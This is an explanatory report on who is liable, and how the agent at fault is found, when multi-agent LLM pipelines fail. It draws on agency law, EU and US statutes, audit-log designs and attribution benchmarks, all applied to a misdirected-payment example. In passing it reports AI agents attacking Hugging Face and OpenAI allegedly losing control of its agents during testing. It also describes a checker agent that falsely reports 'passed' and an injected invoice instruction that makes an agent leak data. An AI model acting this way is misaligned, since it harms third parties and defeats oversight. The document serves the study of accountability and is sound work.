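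In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to honour. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Desai and Riedl (2026) cite the case in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, expect arguments like the airline's to keep failing.

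### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Even after the software is ruled out, many people could be responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone as responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. In the invoice pipeline, one engineer left the bank account out of the checker's comparison, a manager chose a cheap model for the reader, and the officer approved the batch. Each can truthfully say that the payment would not have gone through if somebody else had acted differently.

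Delegation between companies makes accountability harder to establish. Solozobov argues that when agents pass decisions across commercial boundaries, the relationships that normally support accountability lose the evidence they depend on. Yet when many people contribute to a failure, more than one may be at fault. An engineer and a manager may both have been careless, for example, and it is then difficult to prove this and divide the loss.

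An organisation can also avoid responsibility for an accident by blaming whoever was closest to it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because blaming the person protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. An approval screen that reads "invoice 881: checked, passed" could similarly mislead a finance officer if the checker compared only the amount.

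A human who takes the blame for an AI's mistake is not always a crumple zone. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case that Gabison and Xian analyse, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge punished the lawyers and their firm, and OpenAI bore no responsibility, because the lawyers owed the court accurate information. Unlike an officer who has ten seconds and an "approve" button, they had time to look up the decisions. They went on defending them for weeks after the judge asked to see them.

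The crumple zone mostly concerns accountability rather than liability. Employers are usually liable to outsiders for what employees do in the course of their work, so Hartley Castings would claim from the company, while the officer would risk a disciplinary hearing.

### The rule for agents who appoint subagents

Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) covers human agents who delegate their work to others. The *Restatement* summarizes American case law, and courts often follow it although it does not bind them. It defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for a principal, and "for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible to the principal". Suppose a landlord hires a manager to collect rents, and the manager hires a bookkeeper who sends the rents to the wrong account. The landlord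 can claim from the manager, even though the bookkeeper made the mistake.

Some of the rule's assumptions about agents fail for software, but its roles seem to fit a pipeline very well. If the officer's company is the principal, the orchestrator is the agent and the checker is the subagent, the orchestrator would answer to the company for the checker's mistakes.

In agency law, an agent must be a person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's list of who counts as a person: individuals, organisations with legal capacity, governments, and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. A language model is none of these, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Legally, then, the company is using several pieces of software at once, and the orchestrator appoints no agents.

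A legal agency relationship begins when the principal asks the agent to act and the agent consents. Gabison and Xian argue that current AI agents cannot give real consent, partly because small changes in wording or distracting context alter their behaviour. They think this could expose the firms that provide agents to liability those firms have not considered. The lack of real consent is also one reason some scholars prefer to treat an AI agent's failure as a product defect.

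**The principal controls the agent.** According to Gabison and Xian, courts ask whether the principal could have exercised control, even if it did not. The invoice company can set permissions and stop the pipeline, so it would probably meet this test. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behaviour, which breaks up the two-party relationship that agency law assumes. They do all shape it, but that may matter less for the legal result, since employers are liable for their staff even though they do not control how their staff were educated.

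**The agent had authority to delegate.** This assumption carries over best. An agent normally may not appoint a subagent. Kolt gives two exceptions: the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal communicated, that the principal consents, or an emergency makes it impossible to ask. What an AI agent "believes" is contested, but a company can avoid that question by stating in the orchestrator's permissions which agents it may create or hire. The emergency exception is riskier for software than for people, because a thief can easily write an email that sounds urgent.

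Making an agent responsible for its subagents' mistakes gives it a reason to choose them well. A manager who has to pay for a bookkeeper's mistakes will probably check references. Kolt doubts that this works on AI agents, which do not necessarily care about money and often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were competent, so incompetence does not explain every case, but a fine would not have deterred them either. Kolt also cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that programming an agent to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent.

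So section 3.15 cannot make an orchestrator responsible for anything. Desai and Riedl suggest using agency law instead to specify which harms to avoid, and then looking for software that avoids them. An interface that refuses payments to unregistered accounts restrains an AI agent much as the threat of a lawsuit restrains a human agent.

The rule still applies to the companies behind the AI agents. If the invoice company hires a bookkeeping firm to pay its bills, and that firm hires a second firm to check them, the bookkeeping firm may well be an agent and the second firm its subagent, whatever software either runs. Kolt notes, however, that it can be unclear whether someone is a subagent or merely provides services.

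Gabison and Xian write that a company that carelessly picks its first AI agent may be liable to outsiders for negligent selection if the agent harms them. Once that agent picks others, they think a court is more likely to treat the company's fault as negligent supervision. A company whose orchestrator creates subagents on demand would then have to show that it monitored what the orchestrator created. The standard would rise with the stakes, so booking a holiday would need less supervision than ordering materials for a public building.

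### Statutes and guidance that bear on pipelines

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it professionally. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, write technical documentation, build in logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. That last duty is close to a rule against moral crumple zones, in which people take the blame for systems they had little control over. A company that builds a high-risk pipeline for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

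Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The list includes uses such as recruitment and assessing individuals' credit but not paying suppliers, so the duties would probably not apply to the invoice pipeline even after they begin. The Act punishes breaches mainly with fines, which do not compensate anyone for a loss.

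The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, which could matter for a bought-in subagent. However, only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury or harm to property that they do not use exclusively for work. The directive would therefore help someone injured by a delivery agent's drone, but not a company that loses £4,200 from its bank account.

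California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as Assembly Bill 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending itself by asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The section has applied since 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still present evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was partly to blame. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying that an agent acted on its own, but it can argue that another company was at fault for what that company's agent did. The section doesn't settle whether a developer or a user should pay.

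Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, to allocate responsibility among developers, suppliers, deployers and users, and to identify the points at which a human has to approve an action. It also warns that human overseers may come to trust a system that has usually been right. Organisations remain legally accountable for their agents under existing law, so the framework would mainly help a court or a customer judge whether a company had been careful.

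### California's suit against OpenAI

In the most prominent legal test so far, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

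Section 1714.46 gives nobody a right to sue, so Bonta relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The emphasis on foreseeability still matters because a company that can no longer blame its agents' autonomy will probably argue that it could not have predicted what they did. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July.

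Bonta handles the problem of many hands simply, by treating the actions of hundreds of agents, and of the staff who missed the warnings, as the conduct of one company. That is easier here than in most pipelines, because OpenAI developed the models, ran them and controlled the test. A ruling might therefore do little to clarify a developer's liability when a customer builds the pipeline. Florida's suit over ChatGPT may be a closer comparison for an injured customer. It includes negligence and strict liability claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), though it concerns a chatbot rather than a team of agents.

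Two proposals in the US Congress, neither of them law, would put more of the burden on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A company that deploys an agent and loses its own money might count as the developer's customer rather than a third party, in which case neither proposal would obviously help it.

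### The misdirected payment when one company runs every agent

Suppose the company controls all five agents, rents the underlying model from a developer, and pays the thief's £4,200 invoice. The answers below follow general principles of American law, but another country's law could apply because of the contracts or the place of business.

The company normally still owes Hartley Castings the £4,200, since paying a stranger doesn't settle a debt. It might resist paying again if Hartley's carelessness had helped the thief, for example by letting someone take over its email account. Arguing that the orchestrator chose the wrong account wouldn't help the company, because the orchestrator is its tool. Section 3.15 doesn't help either, because there is no separate agent for the company to claim from.

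A claim against the model's developer would be weak, because every agent did the task it was given and the company's design included no step to compare the account with the supplier register. The claim would be stronger if the payment agent had ignored a clear instruction to refuse new accounts. Even then, the developer's terms might limit its liability, and the developer would ask why the company had relied on an instruction when ordinary software could have blocked the payment.

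The finance officer's responsibility depends on what the screen showed. If it showed the old account, the new one and a warning that the change came from an email, the officer should have phoned Hartley and should explain why they didn't. If it showed only "passed", whoever designed the approval step and whoever in management accepted it should give the explanation.

If the pipeline misreads a genuine invoice for £4,200 and pays £42,000, the extra £37,800 goes to an honest supplier, who would normally have to return it. The error is nine times as large as the theft but may cause the company little more than embarrassment, unless Hartley goes bankrupt before repaying the money.

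### The misdirected payment when another firm supplies the checker

Now suppose the company buys the checker as a service. It can no longer inspect or change every agent itself, so it has moved from what Reid and colleagues call singular governance towards federated governance. The company still owes Hartley the £4,200, but it can claim from the checker's provider.

Whether the claim succeeds depends mostly on what the vendor promised. If the vendor promised only that the checker would match amounts to purchase orders, the checker worked as promised and the vendor owes nothing. If the vendor promised that it would verify bank details against the company's register, the vendor broke its promise. Even if the company wins, a cap on damages could prevent it from recovering its full loss. With a cap of £3,000, it would still lose £1,200.

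If its contract with the vendor doesn't help, the company might sue for negligence, but many American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial loss between businesses that could have dealt with the risk by contract. If a court heard the claim, the vendor could point out that the company ignored its own register. In most states, a court that found the company 40% at fault would cut the award to £2,520. To win any award, the company would also need the vendor's records of what the checker received and did.

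The subagent rule can help when a pipeline handles a client's money. Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs the pipeline, buys the checker from a vendor and pays £4,200 of its client's money to the thief. If the law treats the vendor as the bookkeeper's subagent, the bookkeeper is responsible to the client for the vendor's mistake, even if the client does not know the vendor exists. If the vendor is only a contractor, the client may have to prove that the bookkeeper was careless in choosing or supervising it.

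Courts may also have to decide how several firms share a loss, and Gabison and Xian describe two approaches. Suppose a court finds the bookkeeper 70% to blame and the vendor 30%. Under separate liability, the bookkeeper owes the client £2,940 and the vendor £1,260, so if the vendor is bankrupt the client loses £1,260. Under joint and several liability, the client can recover the whole £4,200 from the bookkeeper, who then has to pursue the vendor for its share. Courts do not favour dividing liability by contribution, because contributions are hard to estimate. When courts cannot separate the causes, they apply joint and several liability, and Gabison and Xian think they will be tempted to do so in cases about multi-agent systems.

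### Whether the deployer or the developer should pay

The case for making the deployer pay is that the deployer decides what the agents do. The invoice company gave a language model access to a bank account, and it could have added a register lookup at very little cost. A model developer cannot anticipate every way customers will use its product, and Gabison and Xian note that providers do not want to accept risks they cannot quantify. If developers covered every bad payment, deployers would also have less reason to check their own pipelines.

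Developers, on the other hand, know far more about their models and are often the only ones who can change them. Gabison and Xian point out that users may be unable to assess an agent's defects or modify the agent when they find one. A small business that rents a model cannot retrain it. When one flaw affects thousands of customers, it seems wasteful to make each of them find and work around it.

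Both arguments rest on the same principle from the economics of law, that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Who that is depends on the fault. Suppose 1,000 companies deploy the same model, and each could block forged bank details with a £300 register lookup, for £300,000 in total. If the developer would have to spend £2 million to make the model better at spotting forgeries, and the model would still miss good ones, the deployers should bear that risk. But if the model also misreads decimal points, and the developer could fix this once for £200,000 while the deployers would each have to spend £1,000 on a second reader, or £1 million in total, the developer should bear the cost of misread amounts.

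A similar argument applies to the suppliers of subagents. Gabison and Xian warn that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody an incentive to improve the subagents. In practice, the company behind the orchestrator would pay. It might pass the cost to a careless vendor through a contract, but only if it had the bargaining power to get one.

Making both developer and deployer liable is most attractive when the victim is an outsider. The firms can agree in advance how to share losses, perhaps with a liability firebreak, but the victim has no contract with any of them and cannot tell which agent failed. Gabison and Xian think courts may go further in such cases and infer carelessness from the harm itself when a system is too opaque to examine, or even apply strict liability to multi-agent systems as a risky activity. The drawback of shared liability is that victims will tend to sue the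 richest firm, however small its part in the failure, and that firm may then refuse to work with small, uninsured vendors.

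## Finding the agent at fault and sharing out responsibility

Attribution is finding which agent, and which step, caused an outcome. The invoice company needs it to recover money from the checker's vendor, because it has to show that the checker let the wrong figure through. Engineers need it to know which part of the pipeline to repair.

Suppose Hartley Castings sends invoice 902 for £4,200 and the reader agent records £42,000. The purchase order gives the right price, but the checker agent skips the comparison and reports "passed". The orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay, and it sends £42,000.

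An investigator can fail to explain this payment in three ways. The record may be incomplete, so nobody can tell where the £42,000 came from. The record may be complete but so long that the investigator picks the wrong step. Or the investigator may find every mistake and still have no single culprit, because the reader made the error and the checker should have caught it.

### What the record has to contain

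Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, requires six fields in every log entry and calls them the attribution tuple:

- the call chain, from the person who made the request through each agent that passed it on;
- the planner, which is the agent that chose the action;
- the executor, which is the agent that called the tool;
- the tool;
- the authority, meaning the permissions that everyone in the call chain has in common;
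- the constraints that software evaluated for this action, with their results.

With the data that the agent received and some protection against tampering, the entry for the payment might look like this:

```
entry:                  17
time:                   2026-11-30 16:02:11
call chain:             finance officer > orchestrator > payment agent
planner:                orchestrator
executor:               payment agent
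tool:                   bank transfer
authority:              pay registered accounts, up to £50,000
constraints evaluated:  account on supplier register (pass)
                        amount within limit (pass)
input:                  pay Hartley Castings £42,000, invoice 902
source of amount:       reader (entry 5), passed by checker (entry 11)
result:                 bank accepted the transfer
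previous entry's code:  9c41e7
signed by:              payment software
```

The payment agent had permission to pay, and software checked the account and the limit. The entry records no check of the amount against the purchase order. Besanson's field lists only the constraints that software evaluated, so the investigator finds the missing constraint by comparing the entry with the company's declared payment rules.

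The log line that gives the source of the amount is not part of Besanson's tuple, but this investigation depends on it. The reader agent is not in the call chain because it delegated nothing. A log can therefore record a perfect call chain for every payment and still leave out the agent that made the mistake.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures of how well a log preserves these chains. Both start at the agent that acted and count back towards the person who made the request, stopping at the first gap:

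*Attribution completeness = actions with the whole chain recovered ÷ all relevant actions*

*Attribution chain depth = total parties recovered ÷ all relevant actions*

Suppose the pipeline makes ten payments, each with a chain of three parties. The log preserves the whole chain for eight payments and only the payment agent for the other two. Completeness is 8/10, or 0.8. Depth is (8 × 3 + 2 × 1)/10, or 2.6, which is good for chains of three but would be poor for chains of six. A company must know the true chains to calculate either measure, so it can do this in a test but not during a real investigation.

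When several components jointly produce an outcome, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph that links two components if one's output influenced the other's action. The reader belongs in the graph for invoice 902 even though it is not in the chain.

Summarizing the log can also remove evidence. If the orchestrator replaces the checker's entries with "the checker approved invoice 902", it removes the evidence that the checker never compared the amounts. Besanson wants the log to be a tree, with each subagent's entries kept whole under the assignment that produced them. Otherwise, after a long series of handoffs, every action can have a named agent but no clear connection to the original request. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that appears nowhere in the log, no number of other entries can show whether the agents followed it. For example, if a second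 person must approve large payments but the log never records who approved them, nobody can use it to check whether the rule was followed.

The log also has to be trustworthy, since the people who keep it may have reasons to change it. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. At the second, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, the log is hash-chained: each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. At the highest, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the company's system. Signing an old log helps little, because someone may already have altered it.

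Keeping such records need not be slow. Nian and colleagues cite a system called Aegis that produced signed, hash-chained records and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call. Aegis recorded which agent made each call but not the full delegation chain behind it, so a company using it might still be unable to trace a payment back to the officer.

### How much an incomplete record matters

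In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how missing information affects the search for the agent at fault. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and step in each. With the full record, an AI investigator identified the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of how the system was set up, it identified the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%.

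Missing inputs make it harder to find the agent at fault than missing descriptions do. This makes sense in the invoice case, where a log that keeps only outputs would contain the checker's "passed" but would not show whether the checker had ignored the purchase order or never received it. The checker would be at fault in the first case, and whoever wrote its assignment would be at fault in the second. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures in an older collection that records only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them.

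Sometimes the log is lost, for instance when someone copies an agent's answer into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes hiding a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. According to Nian and colleagues' summary, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent in groups of four to six. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was 22–24%, against at most 4% for the alternatives. The method might help with a long report, but a payment record with a few short fields probably contains too little text to carry the signal.

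### Finding the decisive step

An investigator with a complete log may still fail to identify the agent at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the standard test for this problem, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and having the later steps go right as well, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they take the earliest as the correct answer.

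The task is hard for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels before they discussed the difficult cases. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent at fault at most 53.5% of the time, and the step at most 14.2% of the time.

Newer models do far better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave several current models the logs and asked for the faulty step. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the older GPT-4o but used a more careful procedure called EMFA. The table gives the percentage of failures in which each approach identified the right agent and the right step. The short logs come from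 automatically assembled teams of agents and average about nine steps. The long logs come from a hand-built system and have up to 130 steps.

| Approach | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o with EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
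| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Small differences between the rows mean little. Liao and colleagues used all 126 short logs and 58 long ones, but the percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test set of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If the test set was that small, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by only one right answer on the long logs, 11 against 10.

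EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards to find which earlier steps supplied the information used there. It then works forwards, marking where an error entered, where other agents copied it and where someone corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful action. This produces at most four suspects, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. For invoice 902, the procedure should distinguish the reader, which introduced the £42,000, from the payment agent, which only used it. Removing the part that follows errors from step to step cut accuracy on the long logs from 32.8% to 1.7%.

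Zheng and colleagues suspect that models detect more failures than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out the faulty step from a model's internal activity as it processed the log. With the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe was right on 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of prompting the model. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and the parts that produced the answer raised the model's own score to 30.2%. However, the probe was trained on failures that experts had labelled, so some of its advantage may come from general patterns, such as how early the faulty step tends to occur.

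An investigator that finds the step at fault about half the time is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but not nearly good enough to settle a dispute with a vendor. The invoice pipeline should be an easier case than the benchmark, whose tasks are mostly open-ended research questions. Each subagent does one job per invoice, so identifying the agent is almost enough to identify the step. Finding the step would be much harder with an orchestrator that handled the same invoice twenty times.

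### Failures with more than one answer

The benchmarks' rules assign fault for invoice 902 to different agents. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues use, the reader is at fault, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have prevented the overpayment. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker. In their view, an error is not decisive while a later agent has the explicit job of catching it, because the system can still recover. Failure becomes inevitable only when that agent fails to catch the error.

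Under this rule, which agent is at fault depends on the job descriptions. If the company never told the checker to compare amounts, the blame returns to the reader. If the orchestrator also had an explicit duty to check the amount before payment, it had the last chance to recover. The rule seems sensible for deciding which agent neglected a duty, but it could mislead an engineer, because a reader that confuses £4,200 with £42,000 needs repair regardless of which agent should have caught the mistake.

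Experts who work without such a rule often give different answers. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper keeps these disagreements and ranks steps by how many experts marked them, so that engineers can start with the faults that all three found.

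They also argue that models appeared bad at attribution only because earlier tests accepted a single answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the faults that different experts had found. This suggests that some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable, but it doesn't invalidate the low scores above, because a test that accepts several answers is easier to pass. *ASCon* (2026) likewise defines the correct answer as a set of agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure.

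Another way around the disagreement is to test a diagnosis by rerunning the task. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a failed run, makes the change that the diagnosis implies, and compares the outcome with that of a placebo change at the same step, because a language model may succeed on a second attempt by luck. The method gives credit for any repair that works, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause. For invoice 902, repairing either the reader or the checker would count. Chen and colleagues found that reruns improved their investigator only modestly, from 30% to 33% of steps.

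Reruns cannot help when no single correction fixes the outcome. Suppose the company uses two readers, both misread the amount as £42,000, and the orchestrator always pays the higher figure to avoid underpaying suppliers. Correcting one reader changes nothing, because the orchestrator still pays the other's figure. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, whichever reader ran first is at fault, because the definition assumes that every later step then goes right, including the second reader's. Liao and colleagues let the later steps run as they would have done, so under their definition neither reader made a decisive mistake. The first result depends arbitrarily on the order in which the readers ran, and the second is hardly better, because both misread the page.

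### Weights based on delegated authority

If several agents contributed, a company could give each a share of the responsibility instead of choosing one. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, bases the shares on how much authority each agent passed on. A degree of delegation, *a*, runs from 0, where the subagent only makes a recommendation, to 1, where it acts without review. In a chain of *k* subagents, agent *j* has the weight

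*wⱼ = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aⱼ) × (1 − aⱼ₊₁)*

and the last agent, which has nobody to delegate to, has

*wₖ = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ*

The product is the authority that reached agent *j*, and the final bracket is the fraction of it that the agent kept.

To apply this to invoices, suppose the company rearranges the pipeline into a single line. The orchestrator gives the job to a purchasing agent, which gives the checking to the checker, which gives the reading to the reader. The three degrees of delegation are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5:

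- purchasing agent: 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18
- checker: 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.36
- reader: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

These add up to 0.90. Sun states as a lemma that the weights always sum to 1, but the proof contains a slip. Each weight except the last is the difference between one product and the next, so everything in the sum cancels except *a₁*, which is 0.9 here. The missing 0.10 is the authority the orchestrator kept when it delegated the job. Giving the orchestrator a weight of *1 − a₁* brings the total to 1.

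One sentence in Sun's paper attaches each degree to the agent that delegates the task rather than the one that receives it, but the formula makes sense only if *a₁* is what the orchestrator gives to the first subagent. The correction is small in this example, but if the orchestrator had passed on only 0.3 of its authority, the original formula would have left 70% of the responsibility unassigned.

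Sun also proves an upper limit on any one agent's weight, which is meant to show that no agent in the chain can bear all the responsibility. With these figures the limit is 0.999, so it rules out almost nothing. The paper describes planned experiments but reports no results.

More seriously, an agent can reduce its weight, and so its responsibility, by supervising less. If the checker stops reviewing the reader's work and raises the last degree from 0.5 to 1, its own weight falls from 0.36 to 0 and the reader's rises to 0.72. This conflicts with the orchestrator's duty to check results, which it keeps after delegating. It is also unclear what passing on half the authority to read a number would mean in practice, or who would measure it.

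### Responsibility based on what would have changed the outcome

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They start with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. If that alone would have changed the outcome, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. If other things would have had to change first, they count the fewest such changes, *k*, and the degree is

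*1 / (k + 1)*

An agent whose conduct played no part in causing the outcome gets 0.

In the earlier example of a single line of agents, the reader misreads the amount, and the checker, the purchasing agent and the orchestrator could each have caught the error. If any one of these three had, the company would not have overpaid. No other change is needed, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. The reader also has a responsibility of 1, since a correct reading would have been enough.

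Readers A and B supplied the same wrong figure, so correcting A's alone would not have changed the payment. If B had been right, A's mistake would have decided the payment. A's mistake becomes decisive after one other change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and by the same reasoning so is B's. If ten readers all made the same mistake, each one's would be 1/10.

These scores depend on the company's design as well as the readers' conduct. If the orchestrator had stopped the payment whenever the two readings differed, a correct figure from either reader would have prevented the loss, so each would get 1, even though their mistakes would be the same. Because the orchestrator paid the higher figure instead, the second reader added another way for the payment to go wrong, when it could have served as a check.

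Investigators also have to decide whose conduct to consider. The bank could have refused the transfer, so its responsibility is also 1, even if it had no reason to refuse. Chockler and Halpern address this with a separate measure, blame, which averages an agent's responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted. A payment agent that received a record marked "passed" and had no reason to doubt it might have a responsibility of 1 but very little blame.

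### Why the two methods disagree

For the same misread invoice, Sun's corrected weights are 0.10, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.36, while Chockler and Halpern give all four agents a degree of responsibility of 1. Sun's weights describe how the agents divided up a decision before anything went wrong, so they would be the same if the reader had copied the page perfectly and the checker had made the mistake. Chockler and Halpern's degrees measure how close each agent's conduct came to deciding a particular failure.

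The difference is clearest when an agent does its job. Suppose the checker compares the amounts and reports the mismatch, but the purchasing agent ignores the warning. Sun's formula still gives the checker 0.36. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives it 0, because its conduct did not help cause the payment.

Chockler and Halpern's measure suits an engineer who wants to know where one repair would have been enough, which is at any agent with a score of 1. The scores cannot be used as shares of the loss, because they can sum to more than 1. If four agents each score 1, nothing in the measure justifies assigning each a 25% share. Firms that want to agree shares in advance need figures that sum to 1, as Sun's do once the orchestrator is included. The firms can at least settle authority beforehand, although they would have to stop each other from escaping responsibility by delegating everything.

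Sun's formula also assumes that the agents work in a chain, so it gives no result for two readers working side by side, or for the original invoice pipeline, where the orchestrator assigns work directly to four subagents. Chockler and Halpern's measure works for both cases if someone can say what would have happened in each alternative. Neither method establishes whether an agent breached a duty or which company is legally liable.

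### Charging the orchestrator for its subagents

*KYA* (Know Your Agents; Quadri, 2026) takes a simpler approach, giving every agent, human user and automated service a trust score from 0 to 100, starting at 50. The score falls with misconduct and recovers over time. An attempt to use a tool outside the agent's permitted set lowers the score by 3 points, a data leak by 10, and an attempt to reach another customer's data by 15. An agent scoring 40 or above counts as neutral, one scoring below 40 counts as risky, and one scoring below 15 is blocked.

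When a subagent misbehaves, the software deducts points from the orchestrator that set it to work, not from the subagent. Quadri wants to stop an orchestrator from keeping a clean record while the subagents it directs break the rules. If four of its subagents each leak data within a short time, the orchestrator's score drops from 50 to 10 and it is blocked.

The charge is reasonable when the orchestrator decides what the subagent can do. An orchestrator that gives the reader access to the payroll files has contributed to any leak of those files. The charge is much less reasonable in the invoice pipeline, where the company decides what the subagent can do. If a planted instruction in an invoice leads the reader to send out confidential data, the orchestrator may have had no way to prevent it. Lowering the orchestrator's score would then misdirect the company's attention. Blocking the orchestrator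 could stop every payment while the vulnerable reader stayed in use.

Unfair scores matter because people use them to decide which agents to restrict. Suppose ten orchestrators share one faulty reader, and it leaks data once while working for each of them. Each orchestrator's score falls from 50 to 40, which still counts as neutral, while the reader's stays at 50. After ten leaks, no agent is rated risky, and the reader that caused them all has the highest score. An investigator could find the pattern in the detailed log that the software also keeps, but only after someone thought to look.

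KYA separately raises an orchestrator's risk rating for delegating to agents already rated risky, which at least reflects a choice the orchestrator may have made. A fairer version would penalize the subagent for what it did and the orchestrator for failures within its control, such as granting too much access or ignoring a warning. The reader would then lose 10 points for each leak, and the fourth leak would lower its score from 20 to 10 and block it. But none of the listed penalties would apply to any agent for invoice 902, because misreading an amount doesn't violate a permission or leak data.

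## How one error becomes a cascading failure

The reader agent recorded £42,000 instead of £4,200 for invoice 902, and the mistake cost the company money only because the checker, the orchestrator and the payment agent each accepted it. In a cascading failure, other agents accept one agent's error and carry it through later stages.

### Cascades and failures that resemble them

An error is isolated if no other agent relies on it, however large it is. If the reader misspells the supplier's street and no later agent uses the address, the record is wrong but the error doesn't affect any other agent's work. A misread amount is also an isolated error if the checker notices it and sends the record back.

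Several agents can fail together without passing errors to one another. Suppose the company has two readers that run on the same model, and both overlook a faint decimal point in "4200.0". The errors share a cause, but neither caused the other. One test for a cascade is whether correcting the first agent's output would have prevented the later errors. Correcting one reader would not have helped the other, which read the page for itself. By contrast, correcting the reader's record of invoice 902 would have given every later agent the right amount.

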